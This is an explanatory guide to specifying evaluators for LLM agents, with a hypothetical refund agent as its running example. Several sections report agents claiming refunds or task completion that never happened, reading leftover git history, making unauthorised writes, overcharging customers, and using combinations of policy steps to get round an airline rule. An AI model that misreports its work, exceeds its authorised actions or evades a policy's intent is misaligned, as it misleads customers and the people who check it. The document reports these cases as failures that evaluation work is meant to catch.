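# How to specify an evaluator for an LLM agent before building the agent

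## What is being evaluated, and with what

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with a second program that lets the model call tools over many steps. A tool is any function that looks something up or changes something, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The programmer Simon Willison says an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers. To find out whether an agent does its job, a developer needs an evaluator, which consists of test cases, graders that check each attempt, and a rule that turns the graders' verdicts into a score.

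In each pass through the loop, the surrounding program sends the model its instructions (the prompt), a description of each tool, and the conversation so far. The model replies with either a message or a structured request to call a tool. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model can only request a tool call, so the program has to run the tool. The program then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model finishes or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the path in advance. In an agent, the model chooses each next step, so a developer usually cannot write down one correct sequence of steps and compare every run with it.

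### A refund agent for an online shop

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that handles refunds and nothing else. The agent has four tools:

- `verify_identity` compares the details that a customer gives with the account and returns a match or no match.
- `get_order` returns an order's items, price and delivery date.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, pays the money and writes a row to the refunds table.
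- `escalate` opens a ticket for a human member of staff.

The shop's policy has five rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any action on the account.
2. Refund an order only within 30 days of delivery.
3. Pass any refund above $100 to a person.
4. Leave the customer's other orders untouched.
5. Tell the customer the amount of the refund.

We assume that the shop's software enforces none of this, so if the agent calls `issue_refund` for $400 on a two-year-old order, the money goes out. Real systems tend to enforce some rules and leave others to the agent. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public set of test cases for comparing agents, simulates airline and retail help desks. Its tools reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but nothing stops the agent from charging for the wrong number of bags. The baggage rule exists only in the policy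 document, so the agent has to apply it.

The developer now has to decide where in the agent to put the shop's rules, and there are two obvious candidates.

| Variant | Prompt | Description of `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt variant | "You handle refunds for the shop", followed by the five rules | "Refunds an order." |
| Tool variant | "You handle refunds for the shop" | "Refunds an order. Call only after verify_identity returns a match, and only within 30 days of delivery. Above $100, call escalate instead. Do not touch other orders. Tell the customer the amount." |

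In the tool variant, the other three descriptions also contain parts of the policy. For example, the description of `verify_identity` requires identity verification before any action on the account. Both variants use the same model and the same four functions.

Whether a rule goes in the prompt or in a tool description probably matters. Rehan (2026) argues in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* that tool descriptions are often better than the prompt at teaching an agent when to use each tool. The paper gives the example of expanding the description "Verify user identity" to tell the agent to call the tool first and to refuse if it fails. When Anthropic built an agent for repairing software, it spent more time on the tools than on the prompt. The agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths until the tool accepted only absolute ones. Neither source compares the same rules in both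 places, so either placement could work better for this particular shop, and the evaluator has to test which one does.

### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

To grade a single answer, a developer needs a question, a reply and a way to compare the reply with the desired one. An agent, however, works in steps, and a mistake in one can carry over to the next. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order at its second step, the customer still gets the wrong sum even if every later step is flawless.

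The agent also changes its surroundings. A refund adds a row to the refunds table, so a second attempt on the same database is a different task. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (a log of changes to code) left behind by earlier attempts.

The same agent also behaves differently from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity across runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even where the tool sequences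 were identical. Much of this variation is harmless, since differences in arguments did not predict failure. Differences in the choice of tools did predict it, with 90.2% of runs correct where the tool sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was not.

Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 long professional tasks, five times per task, and excluded runs that failed for technical reasons. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks shifted between pass, partial credit and fail across repeated runs.

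For the shop, this means that a check comparing the agent's last message with a stored text will fail nearly every correct run. It also means that running each test case once is a poor measure of reliability. The agent will serve many customers, and one that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary below follows Anthropic, with the refund agent as illustration.

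| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | One task with a starting state, an instruction and success criteria | A customer wants money back for $64 headphones that arrived 12 days ago |
| Trial | One attempt by one variant at one test case | The prompt variant's third attempt at the headphones case |
| Transcript | The record of a trial: messages, tool calls and tool results | Everything from the customer's greeting to the agent's goodbye |
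| Outcome | The state of the environment when the trial ends | The rows in the orders, refunds and tickets tables |
| Constraint | One requirement that a successful trial must satisfy | No refund before a successful identity check |
| Grader | Anything that scores some aspect of a trial: a program, a language model or a person | A query that counts new rows in the refunds table |
| Verifier | A grader that is a program and returns pass or fail for a whole test case | A script that checks every constraint of the headphones case |
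| Variant | One candidate version of the agent, which may differ in prompt, tool descriptions, model or structure | The prompt variant, the tool variant |
| Evaluator | The whole instrument: test cases, graders and the scoring rule | All the refund cases, their graders and "share of trials passed" |

A test case for a conversational agent also needs a user for the agent to talk to. In the benchmarks that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines, a second language model plays the customer from a written scenario, and the case includes the initial database and the behaviour the policy requires.

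Usage varies outside this table. Some papers call a verifier an "evaluator". The term that varies most is "harness", which can mean either of two programs around a model. The agent harness runs the agent by calling the model, executing the tools and deciding when to stop. The evaluation harness runs the tests by resetting the database, starting the trials, recording the transcripts and collecting the grades. Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and whatever else defines the agent's behaviour, while Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for the agent harness. A developer tests the model and the agent harness together, so a good model in a poor agent harness gets a poor score.

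### "Your refund is done"

The most important of these distinctions is between transcript and outcome. Suppose the agent ends the conversation with "Your refund of $64 is done." That sentence is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the refunds table contains a row for $64 against the right order. The agent can produce the sentence without calling `issue_refund`.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In one, the agent announced a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. Agents asserted success despite a wrong final state in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% of those in retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. Advani sorted the failures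 by the wording of the closing message, which is crude, but a hand check of 200 failures agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. In telecom support, only 3% of failures were of this kind. This may be because the simulated customer could check the state independently, though Advani warns that a single domain can't establish that. The shop's refund desk resembles the airline and retail tasks because only the agent can see and change the records.

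Newer agents also make false claims of completion in quite different work. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex operated robots and claimed completion at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively. They had often already received evidence of the failure. A fresh model that saw only the last images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

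Checking the outcome also lets the conversation take any course. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one final database state. In one of their cases, a customer wants to return a water bottle and hear how much two options would save. The agent may ask or look up anything. It passes if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64 and the only change to the database is the return of that bottle.

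However, the outcome doesn't reveal every failure. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could submit the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks their policy but leaves the database exactly as it should be. A grader that checked only the database would pass that trial, which is a false acceptance. Similarly, if the refund agent pays the right customer the right amount without verifying who is asking, the refunds table will be correct, and only the transcript will show that the verification call is missing.

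### From the policy to a choice between variants

The whole route looks like this:

```
specification → constraints → graders → test cases → score → choice of variant
```

In practice a developer goes back and forth between the steps, but the headphones case shows what happens at each one. The specification is the five-rule policy, and the developer derives constraints for the case from it. The refunds table must contain exactly one new row, for the headphones order and for $64. The customer's other order, a kettle, must be unchanged. A successful `verify_identity` call must come before `issue_refund`, and a message to the customer must state the amount. Graders can check the refund and kettle constraints from the outcome, and the identity and stated-amount constraints from the transcript. Programs can do nearly all of this grading, but a requirement such as "be polite" would need a language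 model or a person.

One case covers little of the policy, so the developer adds others. In one of them, the order is a $140 coffee machine, and the correct outcome is an `escalate` ticket with no refund. An agent that refunds the $140 fails this case, even if it truthfully reports the refund.

If each variant attempts 30 test cases five times, there are 150 trials per variant. Suppose the verifiers pass 120 trials of the prompt variant and 129 of the tool variant, giving scores of 80% and 86%. The developer still has to determine whether the nine-trial difference is due to chance and whether the verifiers judged the trials correctly. A mistake in an early step also carries through to every later one. If the verifiers count the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, they will fail some correct refunds, and running more trials won't reveal the error. Research has concentrated on the later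 steps. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 355 papers on building agents and found that testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions and requirements for the smallest.

Writing the evaluator before the agent comes from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test and then the code that makes it pass. Kent Beck recalls in *Canon TDD* that he demonstrated the practice to a colleague in October 1995. Agent benchmarks later added hidden tests and checks on the state an agent leaves behind. *SWE-bench* (2023) uses hidden tests for its 2,294 problems from real Python projects, while *WebArena* (2023) checks the state of websites and *τ-bench* checks customer-service databases. By 2026, developers were combining test-driven development with agent evaluation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026)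 describes turning a customer's complaint into a failing test for the agent, and Rehan derives tests from a written specification and then a prompt from the tests. Developers still disagree about how much of an evaluator to write before there is an agent to run.

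## Whether to write the evaluator before the agent

The online shop could write its refund checks before it has an agent, or it could build a rough agent first, watch it fail and write checks for the failures. Experienced developers recommend each approach.

### The argument for writing it first

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Two people who read the same specification will disagree about edge cases.
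2. Writing a check forces someone to settle the disagreement.
3. Criteria that people write after seeing the agent tend to fit what the agent already does.
4. Nobody can compare variants without a fixed yardstick.

Two engineers can read the same document and disagree about how the agent should handle edge cases, which is partly why Anthropic recommends writing tests early. For example, the shop requires identity verification before any action on the account. One engineer may count looking up an order as an action, while another may think only of payments. An agent that calls `get_order` before `verify_identity` would fail under the first reading and pass under the second.

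A check can't be this vague. A program that reads the transcript needs a list of the tools that count as actions, and a program that compares dates needs either "less than 30" or "at most 30". A developer who gets stuck on a line like this can ask the shop's manager before building the agent.

However, the person who writes the check may make the decision without noticing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build checks for a language model that picked well-known names out of tweets. All nine wanted a rule about hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted "Nike" in the answer without the hash sign. The tool that generated the checks gave both the same program, which looked for the hash character and so suited only one of them. The other could refine the rule only after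 grading several outputs.

Anthropic warns that teams who wait too long to set success criteria end up working them out from a live system, so the existing agent starts to define success. An O'Reilly guide to building LLM applications shows how this can happen in a case study that combines several real projects. An education company generated 100 interactions with its own system and used the ones that experts accepted as its test set. The tests compared new answers with the accepted ones, so when an answer scored low on similarity, a reviewer had to work out whether it was bad or just phrased differently.

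The need for a fixed standard is the hardest premise to dispute. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers used one wave of human ratings to tune a system that proposes research ideas. Raters' standards can change before the next wave, so the researchers corrected for this drift when testing whether the ideas had improved. But this premise only requires the evaluator to exist before the comparison, which may come weeks after the first working agent.

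### Anthropic's advice and its examples

In January 2026 Anthropic recommended that developers write tests for planned capabilities before any agent can pass them and then improve the agent until it does. Anthropic often builds features that work well enough today in the hope that models will handle them better in a few months. Tests for these features start with a low pass rate, and when a new model comes out, developers can run them to see quickly which features it handles as hoped.

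In most of Anthropic's product examples, the agent came before the evaluator. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. Its developers added tests later, first for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, started on its tests when the agent already had many users, and built a full system in three months. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, organised its tests around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first, and language models later graded them using criteria from the product team.

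Anthropic concludes that tests speed up development no matter when a team creates them. The examples therefore support having an evaluator, but they are weak evidence for writing it first. Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and a new agent has no failures to draw from. Unlike most teams, the shop can take its first test cases from difficult past tickets, because its human staff have presumably handled refunds for years.

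### The argument for studying errors first

Husain and Shankar (2025), in the FAQ entry *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no" to whether developers should write evaluators before features. They argue that a programmer can predict how traditional software will fail, but a language model can fail in endlessly many ways, so a developer who starts with tests has to guess. The developer may get stuck on what to test, or spend time on measures that don't affect the product's quality.

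Suppose the shop's developer writes an elaborate check that the agent never reveals a customer's home address. None of the four tools returns an address, so nearly every trial will pass. Meanwhile, the agent may be telling customers that the money will arrive "within three days", a promise nobody at the shop has authorised and no rule covers.

Husain and Shankar recommend error analysis instead, which they describe in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025). The developer first collects representative transcripts, or generates synthetic ones if the product has no users yet. A person, ideally one with the final say, then reads them and writes free-form notes. Grouping the notes gives a list of failure types, and the developer writes checks for the types that are worth the effort.

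Better tools haven't changed this position. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) still calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. It describes software that updates the list of failure types as a person annotates and then checks earlier transcripts for each new type, but a person still has to do the reading and annotating.

A test written in advance can also fail an agent for a good solution that nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, while booking a flight. The customer got a better result, but the test marked the trial as a failure. A real airline might not have approved, but its managers could hardly have decided whether to allow the loophole before someone found it.

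Husain and Shankar allow one exception. An early check may be acceptable if a constraint is specific and the developer knows exactly what success looks like, as with "never mention competitors". This exception could cover a lot for a narrow agent, since most of the shop's policy consists of such constraints.

### People change their criteria while grading

The tweet study by Shankar and colleagues provided the main evidence for the objection in 2024. Participants graded the model's outputs as good or bad while the tool generated checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to pass an output if most of its names were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues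 called this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs.

Husain recommends one of the two kinds of drift, adding a criterion after meeting a new failure. People who write the evaluator first are trying to prevent the other kind, such as relaxing the rule on proper nouns to suit the model's behaviour.

Later work found both kinds again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; final version April 2026) studied ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users and five language models. Each wrote criteria for a task after reading only the prompt, then revised or added criteria after seeing three answers.

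The experts could specify a lot in advance. Dietitians set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar before seeing any answers. But they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had read some answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them.

Once all three groups had seen the answers, their criteria also became more alike and often described features the answers already had. For example, a dietitian read an answer that opened with a verdict on the product, then added a criterion that answers should open that way. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the drift is real learning and how much is overfitting, meaning the criteria fit these particular answers too closely. They advise developers to collect experts' criteria before showing any outputs, and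 to have the experts review outputs afterwards if money allows. They haven't tried this procedure or tested whether the resulting criteria give more reliable scores.

In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of LLM graders refined the scores that a model gave to items such as essays and CVs. These participants too discovered their criteria gradually. One, who wondered whether the list would ever be complete, also wanted a fixed rule that no essay under 5,000 characters could score above 5.

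All three studies are small, and their participants judged text, not an agent's changes to a database. A dietitian's idea of a clear answer can reasonably change after seeing examples. But the shop set its 30-day limit for business reasons, so an agent that keeps breaking it is wrong.

### The five refund rules

The developer can write a check for each of the shop's rules before any agent exists. For each check, the table gives a simple version, a question the developer has to answer to write it, and a failure it would miss.

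| Rule | Simple check | Question to settle | Failure the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity first | A match from `verify_identity` comes before `issue_refund` | Is looking up an order an action? | The agent lets a customer guess details until one set matches |
| Refund within 30 days | The refund date is at most 30 days after delivery | What if the order came in two parcels? | The agent tells an eligible customer that it's too late |
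| Pass refunds above $100 to a person | No new row in the refunds table exceeds $100 | Does the amount include postage? | The agent refunds $140 as two payments of $70 |
| Leave other orders untouched | The customer's other orders are the same before and after | May the agent look at them? | The agent promises to refund the kettle next week |
| Tell the customer the amount | The amount appears in a message | Before or after the payment? | The agent announces the refund and the payment then fails |

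The last failure resembles one in *AI Evals*, part of Husain and Shankar's FAQ. Its example is an agent that should tell a customer their order is canceled only after the cancellation tool succeeds.

The developer can catch the failures in the right-hand column without foreseeing all of them. The coffee machine case from the first section requires a ticket and no refund, so two payments of $70 fail it, as does one of $140. The headphones case requires exactly one refund of $64, which catches both the wrongly refused customer and the failed payment. A test that describes the whole correct outcome doesn't need a list of possible failures. So although the right-hand column seems to favour Husain, the argument from endless failures is weaker wherever the developer can specify the correct final state of the database.

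The guessed identity and the promised kettle refund are harder because they leave no trace in the database. A developer might think of them in advance but is much more likely to find them by reading transcripts. The same is true of rudeness, invented delivery times and needless questions.

Writing the criteria after building the agent could do the most damage to the questions in the middle column. A developer who has already watched the agent look up fifty orders before verifying anyone may be tempted to decide that a lookup isn't an action. The shop should answer that question on privacy grounds, and it can do so before the agent exists.

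### Fixed during a comparison, revised between comparisons

The two positions are compatible if the developer writes the known constraints first and adds others as the agent reveals them. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of this idea. It argues that plain test-driven development suits agents poorly because it assumes fixed requirements, allows only pass or fail, and stops at release. The proposed process has four steps: plan the evaluation, develop test cases, evaluate the agent before and after release, then analyse the results and improve the agent. Developers also use results from live use to update the test cases.

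Xia and colleagues based the process on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools and frameworks, mostly from industry. Of the academic sources, 125 evaluated agents only before deployment. Just 39 reported using the results to improve the design, compared with 22 of the 27 tools and frameworks. Their planning step takes a first sketch of the agent's architecture as an input, so the evaluator doesn't strictly come first. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey, still described evaluation-driven development as an emerging idea.

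*We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same compromise as two loops, one that improves the system and one that improves the tests. In its example, a support agent must issue a refund and write a suitable message. The first test might check only the refund call and leave the message for later, which is fine as long as the scores correlate with overall performance.

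If both loops turn at once, though, a higher score could mean a better agent or an easier test. The remedy is to give the evaluator version numbers:

1. Fix version 1, including the test cases, the graders and the scoring rule.
2. Run every variant on it.
3. Read transcripts and note the graders' mistakes, but change nothing until the comparison is complete.
4. Write version 2, with a reason for each change that refers to the policy and not to the scores.
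5. Grade all the variants again with version 2.

In the first section's example, the prompt variant passed 120 of 150 trials and the tool variant passed 129. Suppose the transcripts show that some customers guessed their way through the identity check, so the shop decides to allow only two failed attempts. Under the new rule, the tool variant loses 12 passes and the prompt variant loses two. The tool variant now has 117 passes and no longer leads the prompt variant, which has 118. If the developer had applied the new rule to only one variant, the comparison would have been meaningless. The developer can apply a change like this by regrading the stored transcripts, but a new test case requires new trials.

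Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, recommends versioning the tests alongside the prompts and code. Liang also wants a written justification for every change to a pass threshold, because such a change can matter as much as changing the model.

A fixed LLM grader can gradually stop matching the policy that people intend, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". This can happen when the users, the policy or the mix of cases changes, even if the grader doesn't. If the shop starts selling gift cards, for instance, version 2 of the evaluator may not define "delivery" for them, and the developer needs a version 3 before the next comparison.

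### No controlled comparison yet

No completed study appears to have compared teams that write the evaluator first with teams that write it later. Liang's paper proposes such a study as future work. Teams would build the same application with the same models, documents, team size and time budget. Some would adjust prompts after informal inspection, others would build the system and then run a fixed benchmark, and the rest would write failing acceptance tests before changing anything. After the same number of development cycles, test cases that no team had seen would measure each system's task success, safety failures, robustness and cost.

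The evidence so far comes from practitioners' experience and interviews with a few dozen people. Ge and colleagues found a similar gap across research on building agents, where controlled evaluations are common but evidence from real engineering work is more limited. A study like Liang's would need to cover more than one kind of task, because writing tests first might well help with refund rules but do little for dietary advice.

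## Turning a written specification into checkable constraints

The shop's policy is five sentences of English, and a program can't grade a trial until someone has turned each sentence into a constraint. A constraint is verifiable if the available evidence is enough to determine whether a trial met it. That evidence consists of the state before the trial, s₀, the state after it, s₁, and, if the evaluation harness records one, the transcript, t. A verifiable constraint is therefore a function c(s₀, s₁, t) that returns true or false. A verifier computes every such function for a test case and passes the trial only if all of them return true. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) combines the checks this way in its 507 test cases from business workflows.

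Whether a requirement can be checked depends partly on what the developer records. The refunds table doesn't show whether the agent followed the identity rule, so checking that rule requires the transcript. If the table had no date column, nobody could check the 30-day rule from the final state either.

### What a constraint can be about

The headphones case, in which a customer wants $64 back, needs constraints of five kinds.

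| Kind | What it requires | In the headphones case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A record or event is present | The refunds table has a new row for the headphones order |
| Content | A field has the right value | The amount is $64.00 |
| Structure | The records have the right form and number | There is one new row, with a valid order number and a date |
| Consistency | Two pieces of evidence agree | The amount in the agent's message equals the amount in the row |
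| Preservation | Nothing else changed | The kettle order is the same as before |

Preservation constraints are easy to leave out because a developer writing down what the agent should do may not think of everything it shouldn't change. The validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only that the requested state exists at the end, so an agent that also creates a duplicate record still passes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* stores the complete correct database for each case and compares it with the one the agent leaves behind, which exposes duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

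But an agent can also change a record and change it back, or email the wrong person, and leave a database that looks perfect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks every write. Its benchmark has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user authorised. A program extracts the successful writes from the transcript, ignoring reads and failed calls, and computes:

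```
unauthorised writes = writes made − (authorised writes + routine bookkeeping)
```

A trial satisfies preservation if the agent makes no changes beyond those the task calls for. For example, suppose a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent sends the reply but also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment is a violation, even if it is helpful.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs made an unauthorised write. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but that includes 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question, so any write counted as a violation. Those tasks had no goal to check, so every run counted as achieving it. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised write, and a check of the goal alone would wrongly accept them.

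Leaving out preservation can also distort a comparison of variants. In a smaller test on 115 of the tasks, a prompt that required confirmation cut unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% in three models but lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. A developer who measured only goal completion would see that drop and miss the reduction in unauthorised writes.

### Outcome and process

Most of the constraints in the table concern the outcome, while the identity rule concerns the process.

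*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measured how much an outcome check misses. Cao, Driouich and Thomas ran three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and had a language model grade the transcripts of the trials the benchmark passed. The grader looked for disagreements between what the agent read, what it told the customer, what it did and what the policy allowed. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered direct questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the passed trials contained at least one violation.

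In one trial, the agent told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. The trial passed because the final database matched the benchmark's target state. A consistency constraint that compared the agreed amount with the charge would have caught this.

In the headline range, any violation is disqualifying, so misstating a baggage allowance counts as much as overcharging. The grader was fairly reliable, as a manual review of all 131 flagged airline trials confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Violations were also common enough to reverse a ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 61% on outcomes alone, but 16% to Kimi-K2-Thinking's 27% when a pass also required a clean process.

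A process constraint can also reject a good solution that nobody foresaw, so the shop should write one only where its policy prescribes a procedure, as with the identity rule. The shop shouldn't require exactly one call to `get_order`, because the policy doesn't require it.

Constraints can also forbid actions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions, including forbidden sequences of tool calls and limits on arguments. The tool extracts only explicit rules, which prevents invented constraints but misses any that staff know and never wrote down. Prohibitions alone are not enough, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. The $140 coffee machine case therefore both forbids a refund and requires a ticket.

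Finally, the developer has to decide which constraints are pass/fail and which are graded on a scale. Anthropic describes three options: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. A weighted total suits the refund rules badly, because if each of the five were worth 20 points and the threshold were 80, an agent that never verified anyone could pass every trial. The number of messages or the time taken can be graded on a scale, and the shop can use them to choose between variants that follow the rules equally well.

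### The refund policy as constraints

The table below gives an exact check for each clause. The last row adds a requirement that most shops would want but this shop's policy omits.

| Clause | Evidence | Exact check | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before any action on the account | Transcript | A `verify_identity` call returns a match for this account before the first call to a tool that counts as an action | Does a read-only lookup count as an action? |
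| Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Delivery date in the starting state, refund date in the final state | Refund date minus delivery date is at most 30 | Is day 30 included? |
| Pass refunds above $100 to a person | Price in the starting state, refunds and tickets in the final state | If the amount due is more than $100.00, there is one new ticket for the order and no new refund | Is $100.00 above the limit? |
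| Leave other orders untouched | Starting and final states | Every row that belongs to another order is identical before and after | Does an automatic "last viewed" date count as a change? |
| Tell the customer the amount | Transcript and final state | After `issue_refund` succeeds, a message contains the amount in the new row | Is "sixty-four dollars" acceptable? |
| Be courteous | Transcript | None | Who judges, and by what standard? |

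A check that gets a boundary wrong gives the wrong verdict on the cases that test the rule. "Within 30 days" normally includes day 30, but `< 30` excludes it. The unit matters too. If a parcel arrives at 6 p.m. on 1 March and the agent refunds it at 8 p.m. on 31 March, 30 calendar days have passed, but slightly more than 720 hours. A $100 order isn't above the $100 limit, so a check that uses `>=` would fail an agent for correctly refunding it.

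It is harder to decide whether a lookup such as `get_order` counts as an action on the account. Researchers usually separate tools that read from tools that change something. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) classifies tools as pure calculation, read, write or destructive (making a change that can't be undone), and it counts looking up an order as a read. *SABER* (2025) likewise concentrates its safeguards on the steps that change the environment. On this view, `get_order` isn't an action on the account. Cao and colleagues also separate reads from writes, but they would still audit reads for privacy and authorisation, because an agent can do harm by disclosing what it found.

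Suppose the shop's manager decides that day 30 counts, that the agent may refund exactly $100.00, and that before verification it may look up an order but not reveal any of its details. The last decision adds a constraint. To check it, the developer can give the order an unusual delivery date that the simulated customer never mentions, then search for that date in the messages the agent sends before the identity match. The search could miss a paraphrase such as "last Tuesday", so the developer should also search for likely variants.

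Code can't determine whether a reply is courteous. A program can search for insults or count apologies, but "I'm sorry you failed to read our policy" is rude even though it contains an apology and no insult. Rehan concedes that a property like "be empathetic" is hard to specify precisely. The shop can turn some parts of courtesy into verifiable requirements, such as giving a reason for every refusal, but a person or a language model has to judge the rest.

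### Testing the constraints on people

Anthropic suggests testing a finished case by asking whether two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. The shop can try this by giving two experienced staff the policy and ten transcripts. If they disagree about a transcript, the agent's score on that case will partly depend on whose reading of the policy the developer encoded.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested its own constraints in a similar way. Three people who hadn't written the benchmark judged a sample of writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes, and the program agreed with the majority on 72 of them. On other writes, they reached no majority. They also thought clarification was necessary in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark treats as ambiguous. Even ordinary office requests leave some cases that reasonable people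 would grade differently, and a developer should rewrite or drop those cases.

Anthropic also requires that everything the grader checks be clear from the task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, found that an agent can fail through no fault of its own when a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check one particular location. The shop would make the same mistake if it added the manager's decision about lookups only to the check. Both variants need the amended rule, one in its prompt and the other in its tool descriptions.

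A developer can find many disagreements before running anything. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, puts four questions to every clause of a policy. Applied to the shop, they expose gaps that the five rules hide:

- **Scope:** does the clause cover this situation? A parcel that never arrived has no delivery date, so the 30-day rule doesn't apply to it in any obvious way.
- **Boundary:** what happens at the edges? Day 30 and $100.00 belong here.
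- **Composition:** do the clauses work together? If a customer wants $140 back after 45 days, the 30-day rule points to a refusal and the $100 rule points to a ticket.
- **Assumption:** does the clause presuppose something unstated? The identity rule assumes that the person writing owns the account, but it could be someone who received the headphones as a gift.

The developer then has to keep the checks and the policy aligned. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits a policy into numbered requirements and translates them into rules. The translation must have coverage, meaning that every requirement has a rule, and faithfulness, meaning that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund agent includes a limit of ten turns. If the shop copied that limit, the check would be unfaithful, because the shop's policy doesn't mention turns.

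To test faithfulness, the same paper has a language model describe each coded rule in plain English without seeing the original clause, then compares the description with the clause. Some test of this kind is necessary because a translation can run without errors and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. Refund checks probably fare better because comparing two dates is much simpler than writing in that language, but a coding assistant that writes `< 30` makes the same type of error.

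### The flight change that failed the check

The best-known case of a disputed constraint is the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench's airline policy. Customers of the simulated airline can't change the flights on a basic economy booking, and in one test case a distressed customer wants to fly two days later. The benchmark counts only a refusal as correct. But the policy also lets customers change the cabin on any booking, including basic economy, and change the flights on bookings in other cabins. The model worked out that it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flights.

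Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* praised this behaviour as an insightful and legitimate solution. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the same model, described it as a route to an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent. The system card also reported another route, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one to avoid a "modification". The customer benefited by getting the flight, though at a higher price. Whether the airline benefited depends on why it had the rule.

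The specification is mostly at fault. It permitted each step but didn't address the combination, which is a failure of composition in Cao's terms. In a follow-up, Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes, which supports this diagnosis.

The check was also at fault, because it treated one defensible reading as the only correct one. Cao distinguishes this kind of loophole from a stored answer that contradicts the policy under any reading. A contradiction requires correcting the answer, while a loophole requires a clearer policy or a check that accepts several outcomes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, partly because some answer keys contradict the policy by cancelling flights it forbids cancelling.

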